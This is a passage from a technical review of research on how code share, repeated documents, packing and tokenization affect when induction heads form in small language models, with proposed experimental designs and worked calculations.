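In the additive setting, any harm can't come from seeing less natural language, but the model trains for longer, so any improvement might come from the extra training. Comparing both settings helps tell these explanations apart. Petty judged the models by their performance on tasks, not by their circuits.

Fine-tuning studies are sometimes cited alongside these, but they answer a different question, because a pretrained model already has its induction heads. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 14 base models before and after fine-tuning on code, natural language or an equal mix of both. Either code or the mix gave the best result on 64% of natural-language tasks and 86% of tasks that involved understanding mathematics or code. The 64% is less impressive than it looks, because two of the three kinds of fine-tuning included code, so chance alone would give about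 67% if fine-tuning always helped.

### Measuring how much a head matters for code

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that matter more for some kinds of text than for others. They studied a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer, no MLPs and about three million parameters, trained on part of the Pile.

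Their measure shows how sharply the loss on a chosen kind of text depends on one head's weights. They froze the rest of the model, nudged the head's weights at random many times and recorded how much the loss rose on average. The sampling method mostly avoided weights that raised the loss a great deal or lay far from the trained values. The estimate is

coefficient = nβ × (average loss with nudged weights − loss with trained weights)

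The constant nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it stays near the trained weights.

A single weight shows what this measures. Suppose that moving the weight by v raises the loss by ½av², so a larger a means a steeper rise. The weight then contributes

½ × nβa / (nβa + γ)

With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the contribution is about 0.05 when a is 1, 0.25 when a is 10 and 0.45 when a is 100. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The coefficient is therefore a rough count of the directions in which changing the head's weights makes the model worse.

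On the Pile as a whole, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had low coefficients. Multigram heads, which have memorised many common token sequences, had higher ones. This makes sense, since a long list takes more information to store than a short rule.

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss on code from GitHub. They expected induction heads to matter more on code, where syntax and variable names keep recurring, and multigram heads to matter less, because many of the phrases they store are rare in code. Both predictions were correct. The model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficients on the Pile by the end of training, but on code one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other.

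To check this result, they switched off each induction head and looked at where the loss rose most. These places tended to involve punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher coefficient on code, and looked more like natural language for the other. This reasonably supports partial specialisation, although it rests on selected examples. A count over many samples would be more convincing.

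Wang and colleagues are right to say only that code *may* have significantly influenced the head, because they measured which text the head is useful for, not which text it learned from. LaTeX, citations and tables are also full of symbols, so a model trained without any code might still develop such a head. Their method also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, which they cannot verify, and they trust the ranking of the estimates more than their exact values.

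### Shifting the mix slightly

A related method estimates how a head would respond to a small change in the training mix. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied it to the same kind of two-layer model. If q is the normal mix and q′ is text from GitHub, the altered mix is

(1 − h)q + hq′

They call the response to a small increase in h the head's susceptibility to code. No retraining is necessary, because the response can be calculated from nudged copies of the model:

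susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss from nudging the head, loss on the new text − loss on the normal mix)

The same calculation works for a single token. Suppose most changes to a head that raise the overall loss also make a particular closing brace harder to predict. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, which suggests the head helps to predict the brace. A positive susceptibility suggests the head hinders that prediction. Before comparing tokens, Baker and colleagues subtracted each head's average susceptibility.

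Baker and colleagues used text from 13 of the Pile's sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia, court opinions and LaTeX papers, and found that the heads responded differently to different sources. The researchers warn against comparing the size of the responses between sources, because a source can produce a larger response simply because it differs more from the normal mix. A head with a larger susceptibility to GitHub than to Wikipedia therefore does not necessarily depend more on code.

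Their main analysis therefore looked for patterns across all the sources. They took 20,000 tokens from each, calculated every head's susceptibility to every token, and used principal component analysis to group heads that respond alike. In both layers, the first component accounted for over 95% of the variation. It was nearly the same for all heads and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second component accounted for less than 2% but separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. In the data, it separated repeated token pairs from word endings. The third was linked to closing brackets and included three heads that earlier work had connected with bracket matching.

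The second component picked out the induction circuit in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained with different random seeds, which makes this result much more reliable than a pattern found in one run. These components describe small patterns that can appear in many sources, such as repeated pairs and closing brackets. A head that responds strongly to code may therefore be responding to these patterns rather than to code itself.

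Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a head's susceptibility to a token and the change in that token's loss when they ablated the head, so susceptibilities do not measure reliance in the same way as ablation. Measuring them is also expensive, at about $5,000 for a single checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the approach to Pythia-14M and reports clusters of tokens for natural language, mathematics and code-like syntax, among hundreds of other patterns.

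Wang and Murfet have since provided the best evidence that susceptibilities can predict what training will do. They used the second component to choose the tokens for their reweighting experiment on induction heads. They also tested the method on transformers that classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. Two rules fit all the training examples. One requires proper nesting, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strings such as `))((`, which never appear in training, show which rule a model has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

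Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would make one rule harder to maintain than the other, and trained 100 models on each version of the data. With the original data, average accuracy on the test strings was 31%, so most models counted. Adding strings that were almost properly nested lowered accuracy to 0.4%, and every model learned to count. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of brackets raised it to 50%. They had designed this second change to make counting harder, but it worked by making nesting easier. A small change in the mix of bracket strings can therefore determine which rule a model learns, but the method does not always correctly predict how the change works.

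### Influence that changes during training

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that the same example can help at one point in training and hurt at another, whereas the studies above treat the effect of a kind of text as roughly constant. They used a version of the influence function that avoids the Hessian. It measures whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together across many slightly altered copies of a model. If they do, giving one example more weight in training should help the model with the other.

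A change in how the model solves a problem can change this relationship. In their idealised account, a model in transition gives some weight to an old solution and some to a new one. If the weights are p and 1 − p, the transition adds

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on example 1) × (change in loss on example 2)

to the covariance. The factor p(1 − p) is largest halfway through the transition. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that the new solution lowers the two losses by 2 nats and 1 nat. The transition then adds 0.5, and the examples help each other more. If the new solution instead raises the second loss by 1 nat, the transition subtracts 0.5 and the examples may start to hinder each other.

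A small network that learned facts about animals and plants behaved as this account predicts. At first, an example about a dog helped it learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. Lee, Smith and colleagues confirmed this reversal by retraining the network without the dog example.

They then studied Pythia-14M, sorting tokens from the Pile by their role in the text, whereas Baker and colleagues compared sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia. Opening and closing delimiters, which are common in code and markup, helped each other very early in training, but this relationship soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Averaging over all delimiters hides a difference between types. The opening and closing forms of curly, square and angle brackets came to help each other later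 in training, but those of round brackets did not.

Mutual influence between tokens that complete a repeated pair grew from about step 128 until about step 30,000 and then declined. To track this more closely, the researchers trained their own copy of Pythia-14M with frequent checkpoints and tested it on repeated random sequences. The influence between repeated tokens rose sharply just after the induction heads' scores began to rise.

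Their most useful experiment changed the timing of the training signal. In a three-million-parameter model, they quadrupled, for only 500 steps, the weight of tokens that completed a repeated pair. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order.

| Start of the 500-step window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed, or no stable heads |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
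| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed sooner |

Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. With the later windows, they formed as early as step 5,000. The researchers do not report repeating each window with different seeds, so the exact boundaries may be unreliable, but early training on copying clearly did not help in these runs.

This result seems to conflict with Wang and Murfet's experiment, in which the same fourfold weight on similar tokens made the heads form sooner even though it applied from the start. This may be because they kept the extra weight throughout training, so that the benefit at later steps more than offset any early harm. The result also gives some reason to question Sabry and Belz's decision to concentrate their copying snippets at the beginning of training.

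If code affects induction heads mainly through repeated pairs, when a model sees code could matter as much as how much it sees. This is a conjecture, because none of the comparisons of code shares described above tested it, and Lee, Smith and colleagues did not test code.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to both vary the share of code and follow named circuits through training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* comes close, but its three models differ in architecture as well as training text, so differences in when circuits form could come from either. Wang and Murfet followed induction heads through training but did not vary the amount of code.

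Even taken together, the existing results do not show that code improves reasoning by strengthening induction heads. The comparisons of training mixes mostly use models with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, while the most detailed studies of heads use models with three to 14 million. There is good evidence in small models that repeated pairs strengthen induction heads, so code could do the same if it contains many such pairs. But Zhao and colleagues found that standalone code did not improve reasoning in general, and no one has shown that code changes induction heads in the proportions developers use.

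The missing experiment need not take much compute, because induction heads form within the first few billion tokens and runs that measure only their timing could stop early. Researchers could train the same small model on mixes with 0%, 15% and 30% code, using several seeds for each, and save frequent checkpoints. They would have to take care in choosing the text that replaces the code, because web pages, books and LaTeX papers also differ in how repetitive they are. To find out whether the finished model relies on the heads, they would need to complete at least some of the runs, then switch off the heads and measure both few-shot accuracy and loss on tokens late in a text.

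## Showing the model the same documents many times

Code repeats across training as well as within a context, because programmers copy whole projects and paste the same examples into many files. The two kinds of repetition can have opposite effects on induction heads. When a model first trains on the opening of *Harry Potter*, it can predict the second "Dursley" by looking back at the first, so an induction head lowers the loss. If the model has already trained on the passage a hundred times, its weights may supply the name without the context, so an induction head would help less.

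Training on a memorised passage also does little to strengthen the head. Each update raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.9 when p is 0.1, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Losing the training signal from repeated documents should do little harm by itself if most of the corpus is new. When Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the sequences during the period when Pythia-14M's induction head forms, the head kept developing. If repeated documents damage induction heads, memorising them probably also uses up something the heads need, such as model capacity.

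### Why a middle number of repeats does the most damage

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a series of models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. The researchers kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the subset, so a smaller subset meant more repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when about 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times. It then predicted new text about as well as a normal model half its size.

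They suspect that the damage peaks where the model can memorise the subset but needs much of its capacity to do so:

| Share of the data | Times repeated | Can the model memorise it? | Capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | Probably not, as there is too much text and too few repeats | Little |
| 0.1% | 100 | Yes | A lot |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Yes | Little |

A rough calculation shows why training would push a model towards such a bad trade. A normal model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. Memorised text has a loss of almost zero. If the larger model memorises the repeated 10% but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

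0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly lower than 2.0, so the average improves while predictions on new text get worse. The damage peaked when the loss on the repeated subset approached zero, which supports this account. But Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's capacity the memorised text took up.

Models trained on Python code, half of it repeated, showed a similar pattern. The loss was again worst at a middle number of repeats that depended on model size, though the results were noisier. One possible reason is that the supposedly unique code also contained copies, and the models were trained on it about twice. The researchers measured only the loss of these models, so the experiment does not show whether repeated code damages induction heads.

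### Copying suffers more than general prediction

To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues gave the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measured the loss. They converted each result into an effective model size, the size of a normal model that does equally well. The table shows the reduction in effective size when 3% of the training tokens came from repeated text, at the most harmful number of repeats.

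| Measure | Reduction in effective model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on new text | At most 1.15-fold |
| Prefix-matching score | About 1.5-fold on average |
| Loss on the copied paragraph | Up to 3-fold |

The first figure is consistent with the capacity argument. Memorising 3% of the tokens lowers the average loss only if the loss on the rest rises by less than about 0.06 nats, the increase expected from making the model roughly 1.2 times smaller. The other two figures suggest that repetition disproportionately damages copying.

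The evidence about the heads is weaker than the evidence about copying. Copying suffered disproportionately at every share of repeated data, but the prefix-matching score fell disproportionately only when the share was low. Expressing these declines as a loss of model size also depends on how quickly each measure improves as normal models get larger. If prefix matching improves slowly with size, even a small fall in the score looks like a large loss of parameters.

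Some of the lost copying ability did not involve induction heads. A one-layer model cannot form the standard induction circuit, but it can learn that if "ters" followed "Pot" earlier in a text, "ters" is likely to follow the next "Pot". In the last three mentions of the Potters, the normal one-layer model gave "ters" a probability of over 97%, while the model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%.

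In the most affected two-layer model, with half of its training tokens repeated, the loss on the *Harry Potter* paragraph did not fall from one copy to the next. Shortening the paragraph to 125 characters made no difference, so context length was not the problem. Hernandez and colleagues think a head with the simpler one-layer rule may have replaced the induction head. They examined each head's contribution in a two-layer model but could not clearly tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

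### Later studies reproduce the loss peak but not the damage to heads

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main experiment with newer models of 34 to 344 million parameters. Repeated documents again supplied 10% of the tokens, but larger models got proportionally more training text. The loss on new text again peaked at a middle number of repeats. At worst, the largest model did only as well as one trained on unique text with 67% of the compute.

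The most harmful number of repeats, R, fell as the number of parameters, N, increased:

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96

The worst number of repeats was about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. For a model with 800 million parameters, which is outside the tested range, the formula gives about 66. That is reasonably close to the 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found with a different dataset and training budget.

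Chudnovsky and colleagues also found the peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples and some relevant variables missing. A linear regression has no attention heads, so the peak does not depend on damage to them, and reproducing it does not confirm the earlier finding about induction heads. No later study appears to have measured induction heads in models trained with repeated documents at the harmful rate, so that finding still rests on the 2022 experiments.

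Comparing the two versions of Pythia would not settle the question. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the models for the deduplicated Pile are trained on much of it twice. Finding no difference between the versions would also mean little, because the duplicates in the Pile may not repeat at a harmful rate.

### Larger models and repeated corpora

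Memorising some documents does not necessarily harm a model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and inserted passages into the training data up to 256 times. The models memorised many of the passages without losing general ability. However, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token training set, far less than the 3% that did damage in the 2022 experiments. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

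Developers who run short of text may also repeat the whole corpus. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with new text in models of up to 2 billion parameters. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as the same amount of new text, but later passes were worth less. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion.

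Chai and Xiong found that repeating code harmed small models more than repeating prose. When they trained models on 200 million unique tokens from a single source, 16 passes over GitHub code raised the loss on new code well above its lowest point, while 16 passes over books caused no such rise. Across seven sources, repetition did more harm when the text had more predictable word frequencies. This complicates comparisons of training mixes, because a developer who doubles the share of code by repeating the same files also changes the amount of repetition. Chai and Xiong measured loss, not attention heads, so their results do not show whether extra passes over code weaken copying.

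### Does memorisation compete with copying?

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) gives some indirect support to the idea of competition. Without position-specific attention, its models could not memorise random sequences. In a normal one-layer model, the heads learned to read from fixed positions. An induction head has to find the matching token wherever it is, so a head specialised for this kind of memorisation would probably be poor at copying. But natural documents offer other clues to what comes next, and may not produce the same heads.

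Memorised text can also depend on particular parts of a model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorisation in Pythia happens very early in pretraining. Altering a small set of weights, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers, removed memorised text from the finished model. The induction circuit also needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so memorisation and induction could compete in the lower layers, but this is a conjecture.

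In artificial data, the number of distinct sources affects whether a model memorises their probabilities or estimates them from the context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained models on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. With few chains, a model could memorise all the probabilities. With more than about 256, it could memorise only some and had to estimate the rest from the context. An extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none beyond about 5,000. However, these models saw new sequences from familiar chains rather than exact copies of earlier sequences.

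In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), researchers gave 1.7-billion-parameter models a separate component for copying. On random sequences, these models copied better than ordinary ones but had only four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15. Fewer induction heads formed when another part of the model could do the copying. Memorisation is an analogous but less complete substitute for induction heads, because it cannot help with a passage the model has never seen.

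Memorising repeated documents does not always make a model worse at predicting new ones. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), a model reached almost zero loss on repeated children's stories, yet predicted new stories better than a model trained without the repeated ones. A modified training method confined much of the memorisation to chosen neurons. Switching these neurons off raised the loss on the repeated stories but left predictions of new stories about as good as a normally trained model's.

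Repetition across training can help the circuit form, as it did in the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues and in the Pythia experiments with duplicated text. But none of these experiments showed a model the same documents dozens or hundreds of times. A few extra copies of text useful for copying may therefore help, while many copies of ordinary text may do harm. No experiment has varied both the kind of text and the number of repeats while tracking induction heads.

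### Removing duplicates is not removing repetitive text

The term "repetitive data" can refer to documents that recur across a dataset or to text that repeats within a single document. Developers address the first with deduplication, which compares documents with one another, and the second with filters that look for repeated lines or phrases inside each document.

| Text | Deduplication | Repetition filter |
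|---|---|---|
| A server log with no other copies | Keeps it | May remove it |
| An ordinary essay with 100 copies | Keeps one copy | Keeps all 100 |

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both problems in one training run. Early on, sequences with very little variety, such as one token filling the whole context, made the loss jump. Exact duplicates of long chunks made the loss dip at regular intervals, presumably because the model had already learned them.

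Deduplication can remove most of a web corpus. For *Olmo 3* (2025), deleting exact copies alone eliminated 66% of the documents, and further steps removed near-duplicates and repeated boilerplate. According to *Merlin* (2026), a 2022 study found that deduplication cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

But removing every extra copy is not always best. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that web documents with many copies tended to be of higher quality, although keeping many duplicates made models worse. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) deduplicated their multilingual corpus, then repeated some documents based on their quality and original number of copies. The repetition improved performance further.

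Deduplication that compares only wording can also miss copies that matter when training a capable model, such as a document and its translation. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models become more capable, the two change their weights in increasingly similar ways.

Repetition filters are more likely to remove text that helps induction heads. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) lists common rules for filtering web text, including one that rejects any document with more than 30% duplicate lines. A log or a long table could easily exceed that limit. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a narrower filter for documents in which a short sequence repeats at least 32 times. The developers added it because such text often coincided with spikes in gradient size. This filter would probably remove the "Aczg" sequence, which was among the most influential for an induction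 head in Pythia-14M.

Some filters also work during training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted documents into OLMo 2's training data, some only once. Deduplication would have kept two of these single-copy documents, but the training program detected long runs of repetition in them and masked their entire text, so the model learned nothing from them.

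## Why the effect of a type of data is hard to isolate

When researchers add code to a training mix, they also change how often word pairs repeat, how predictable the text is, how long the documents are and how much other data the model is trained on. Any of these could affect when induction heads form. The tokenizer, the choice of test and chance can also distort a comparison.

### Formats differ in several ways at once

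In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Zhao, Qu and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a public dataset with seven sources. The table gives the mean document length for six of the sources, calculated from the number of documents and each source's share of the tokens. The last column shows how often one of the models ranked the correct next token first in unseen text.

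| Source | Mean length (tokens) | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 1,490 | 77.9% |
| ArXiv papers | 18,000 | 64.6% |
| Wikipedia | 810 | 64.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 680 | 60.5% |
| Books | 132,000 | 50.6% |
| Web pages (C4) | 520 | 50.5% |

Code and ArXiv papers are both more predictable than web pages, but the average paper is 12 times as long as the average code file. An experiment that replaces web pages with either one therefore changes at least the predictability and length of the documents, as well as their format.

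Code is predictable partly because it repeats, so matching code and prose on overall predictability would also remove some of the effect of repetition. Controlling for predictability still seems sensible, because tokens that a model can already guess give an induction head little to learn from. A better measure would be how well a small model predicts each token from only the few tokens before it, since such a model can't copy from further back.

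Some properties can't be separated even in artificial data. Aoyama and colleagues designed their artificial languages to have an entropy of about 6.2 bits per token, similar to English word pairs. The six languages with local dependency came close, at 6.2 to 6.5 bits. The three without it had 9.5, 12.3 and 13.3 bits, because the overall token distribution fixes the entropy when the current token doesn't affect the next. The unpredictability of the text, rather than the lack of local dependency itself, may be why induction heads failed to form in those three.

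The best way to isolate the effect of a type of data is usually to vary one property within a single format, or to add control text that matches the data in as many properties as possible. Chen and colleagues used control text matched on n-grams, domain and entropy.

### Splitting words creates repeated pairs

Suppose a tokenizer splits the function name `parseHeader` into `parse`, `Head` and `er`. The second time the name appears, it repeats two pairs of tokens, even if the words around it are all new. These pairs are also very reliable, because `Head` will nearly always follow `parse` in that file. Aoyama and colleagues note that splitting words this way inflates the number of repeated pairs in natural language, and that a tokenizer that keeps words whole might give different results.

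The inflation probably varies between formats, because a tokenizer built mostly from prose tends to split names in code into more pieces than it does ordinary words. Researchers can check this by counting repeated word pairs as well as repeated token pairs, and by rerunning the experiment with a second tokenizer. They should compare code with prose under each tokenizer separately, because vocabulary size itself affects how quickly models learn to copy. If code brings the onset of copying forward by a similar amount under both tokenizers, word splitting is unlikely to be the main reason.

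### Packing decides which documents share a context

Training sequences have a fixed length, so developers join short documents end to end and cut up long ones, which is called packing. In the usual setup, a model reading one document can also attend to the unrelated documents before it in the same sequence. A 2,048-token sequence holds about four average pages from C4, while an average ArXiv paper fills almost nine sequences. A higher proportion of LaTeX papers in the training data therefore also means fewer unrelated documents side by side.

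Zhao, Qu and colleagues packed the same documents in different ways and compared the resulting models. They measured burstiness by fitting a Zipfian exponent to the token frequencies within each sequence; a lower exponent means burstier text. They averaged few-shot accuracy over seven text-classification tasks.

| Packing | Exponent (2,048 tokens) | Accuracy | Exponent (8,192 tokens) | Accuracy |
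|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 2.122 | 63.5% | 1.976 | 62.4% |
| Documents from one source | 2.119 | 65.0% | 1.951 | 66.0% |
| Similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9% | 1.925 | 69.5% |
| No attention between documents | 2.119 | 70.5% | 1.952 | 71.2% |

In the first three rows, accuracy rises with burstiness, as one would expect from Chan and colleagues' image experiments. In the last row, the sequences are no burstier than those from a single source, yet accuracy is more than five points higher at both lengths. Zhao, Qu and colleagues suggest that burstier packing helps because it puts fewer distracting documents in the context. When they placed an unrelated 256-token document before another document, models trained without the block still gave the unrelated one about half of their attention 256 tokens into the second. Some of this may be harmless, since heads often put much of their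 attention on the first token of a sequence, which here belongs to the unrelated document.

Random packing also increases repetition. It made 28% of the token pairs in a 2,048-token sequence repeats, and 35% in an 8,192-token sequence, compared with about 20% at both lengths when documents were kept apart. Many of the repeats in packed text must therefore be pairs that recur across unrelated documents, and most of these are probably common pairs such as "of the".

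Code was especially sensitive to packing. Blocking attention between documents lowered the loss on unseen code by 0.26 nats with the shorter context and 0.40 with the longer one, compared with 0.05 and 0.09 on C4. Packing code only with other code hardly helped at the shorter length, so an unrelated program seems to interfere about as much as a web page. Packing alone could therefore change the result of a comparison between code and prose. Zhao, Qu and colleagues did not look for induction heads, so it is unclear whether packing also affects when these heads form.

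The simplest remedy is to block attention between documents in every run, which slowed training by only about 4% in their implementation.

### Added text displaces other text

At matched compute, added text displaces other text, as the copying snippets did in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), the retitled study by Sabry and Belz. An extra run can separate the effect of the added text from that of the displacement. The losses in this example are invented:

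| Run | Training text | Loss on new prose (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion tokens of prose | 3.00 |
| B | 8 billion tokens of prose and 2 billion of code | 3.03 |
| C | 8 billion tokens of prose | 3.06 |

B is better than C, so the code helped, but by less than another 2 billion tokens of prose would have. That is why code seems harmful when only A and B are compared. Run C needs its own learning-rate schedule, because run A's learning rate would still be falling at 8 billion tokens. Some of B's advantage over C could also come from training for longer, as in Petty's additive setting.

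Another option is to change how much certain tokens count towards the loss, as Wang and Murfet did, though this makes the other tokens relatively less important.

### The test can resemble the treatment

The prefix-matching test consists of repeated random tokens, as did the forward snippets that Sabry and Belz added to their training text. Because their models had trained on text very close to the test, a high score might not mean that they copied more in natural text. Chen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They used a test made of repeated random tokens to choose influential documents, then scored the retrained heads on random blocks of 8 to 20 tokens, each repeated once.

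Head ablation is only a partial remedy if the task is also artificial, like the random three-token patterns that Chen and colleagues used.

Natural text is a better test of whether the copying is useful, but a model may predict a repeated name from general knowledge without copying it. Researchers could replace each name throughout an unseen document with an invented one, then measure the loss on the second mention with the heads on and off. The model could not know these names from training, so it would have to use the context.

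The estimated onset also depends on the measure. By fitting a formula to prefix-matching scores, Aoyama and colleagues estimated that doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before onset by 23%. The estimate was 34% when they fitted the same formula to how often the whole model completed a repeated pair correctly. An effect of training data on onset is more convincing if it appears in both measures.

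### Earlier formation may not change the finished model

Models trained on different mixes of data may form induction heads at different times but end up similar. In most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, changing the data altered the timing more than the eventual score. However, they concentrated on the period when the heads form. Even their extended record of ordinary Pythia-14M training stops at step 3,000 of 143,000, after the score had levelled off and begun to fluctuate. Sabry and Belz had the opposite limitation, because they examined only finished models.

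Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models that form induction heads earlier reach much the same solution as others or differ in how they use context. Comparing models at the same loss, as well as at the same step, would help answer this. If two models differ at the same step but look alike at the same loss, one data mix has probably just made training faster.

### Single heads and single runs can mislead

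A researcher who follows one head may mistake a change of roles, like the one in Pythia-160M, for a loss of ability. The highest score of any head in a model can also be misleading. In Sabry and Belz's experiments, it came close to 1.0 in the two smaller models but stayed well below 0.5 at one billion parameters. They suggest that the largest model may spread copying over more heads, since it has 24 per layer and the middle one has 16. Tracking every head and measuring copying by the whole model is therefore safer.

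Individual heads are also hard to compare between runs, because head 3 in one run may have a different function from head 3 in another. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads by which tokens they attend to, which works even when their weights aren't comparable. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine runs of Pythia-14M to examine whether heads that help with ambiguous words appear at similar times and in similar places.

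Those nine runs come from the largest public set of repeated Pythia runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended that set to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course at every seed, but the finished models agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also had sudden jumps in the loss and poor final accuracy. If one run in five fails like this, a researcher who trains one model on each of two mixes has a 36% chance of getting at least one bad run. This failure rate is estimated from only ten runs, so the true rate could be quite different.

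PolyPythias does not establish how much the timing of induction heads varies between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues leave the link between seeds and head formation to future work, and their early checkpoints are as sparse as those of the original Pythia models. Each seed also changed both the initial weights and how documents were packed together, because the training program shuffles documents before it joins them. The runs therefore can't show which of the two caused a difference.

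The most direct evidence on timing comes from Aoyama and colleagues, who trained models with three seeds in each of six settings. The standard deviation of the onset across seeds ranged from about 2% to 16%, and was about 7% with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a change in the training mix that moves the onset by 5% would probably be hard to tell from chance without many more runs.

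Most of the retraining experiments also used models with a billion parameters or fewer. Chen and colleagues stopped at 160 million and Aoyama and colleagues at 350 million. Small models may still be informative, because Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic information became readable from their models' internal vectors along nearly the same course at all five sizes. But their largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the measure did not cover attention heads. Running the same experiment at several sizes can show whether an effect shrinks as models grow.

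### A two-by-two comparison

One experiment could deal with several of these problems by varying format and repetition separately. Researchers would prepare four sets of text: code and prose, each with high and low repetition within a context. In every run, one of these sets would make up a fifth of the training text, and the other four-fifths would be identical and in the same order, so displacement of other text could not explain a difference between runs. The architecture, tokenizer, number of tokens, batch size, context length and learning-rate schedule would also stay the same, and the models could not attend from one document to another.

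Suppose the average onset of induction heads, in updates, came out as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | Low repetition | High repetition | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 3,000 | 2,200 | −800 |
| Code | 2,800 | 1,600 | −1,200 |
| Effect of code | −200 | −600 | |

The main effect of repetition is the average of −800 and −1,200, so high repetition makes the onset 1,000 updates earlier on average. The main effect of format is the average of −200 and −600, so code makes the onset 400 updates earlier on average. The interaction is the effect of repetition in code minus its effect in prose, −1,200 − (−800) = −400, so high repetition brings the onset forward by 400 more updates in code than in prose.

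An ordinary comparison would probably be between repetitive code and less repetitive prose, and the whole gap of 1,400 updates would look like an effect of code. The full table shows that 800 of those updates come from repetition alone, 200 come from format alone, and 400 appear only when the two occur together.

Researchers should also compare ratios, because variation in onset tends to grow with the onset itself. Here repetition cuts the onset by 27% in prose and 43% in code, so the interaction also appears in the ratios. If the onset for repetitive code had been 2,050 updates, the cut would have been 27% in both formats, and the small remaining difference between the two cuts, measured in updates, would mean little.

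The interaction is harder to measure than the main effects. Suppose that runs on the same text have a standard deviation of 200 updates and that there are five seeds for each of the four sets. The standard error of a main effect is then

200 / √5 ≈ 89 updates

and that of the interaction is twice as large, about 179. The 95% interval for the effect of format would be roughly −400 ± 190, which is clearly below zero. For the interaction it would be −400 ± 380, which only just excludes zero. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many runs, or 80 instead of 20. Starting the four runs of each seed from the same initial weights might reduce the noise and save some of that cost.

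The harder part is building the text. Selecting natural chunks without repeated pairs worked for Aoyama and colleagues only because the chunks were so short. They found that natural sequences of 1,024 tokens without any repeated pair hardly exist. At ordinary context lengths, "low repetition" can therefore only mean less repetition. Light rewriting could widen the contrast:

| Text | How to build it | What would still differ |
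|---|---|---|
| Code, high repetition | Choose files whose functions resemble one another, and reuse the same variable names in them | More boilerplate, which is easy to predict |
| Code, low repetition | Give the variables in each function names that no other function uses | Keywords and brackets still repeat, and the names are rarer |
| Prose, high repetition | Replace pronouns and synonyms with the full name or term | The style is clumsier and the passages are longer |
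| Prose, low repetition | Choose varied passages, and replace some repeated terms with synonyms | The subject matter changes, and words like "the" still repeat |

Repetitive code and repetitive prose would need to match on frequency and reliability separately. The distance between repeats should also match. Cutting every document to the same length would remove one more difference, but it would also lose the structure of long files and chapters.

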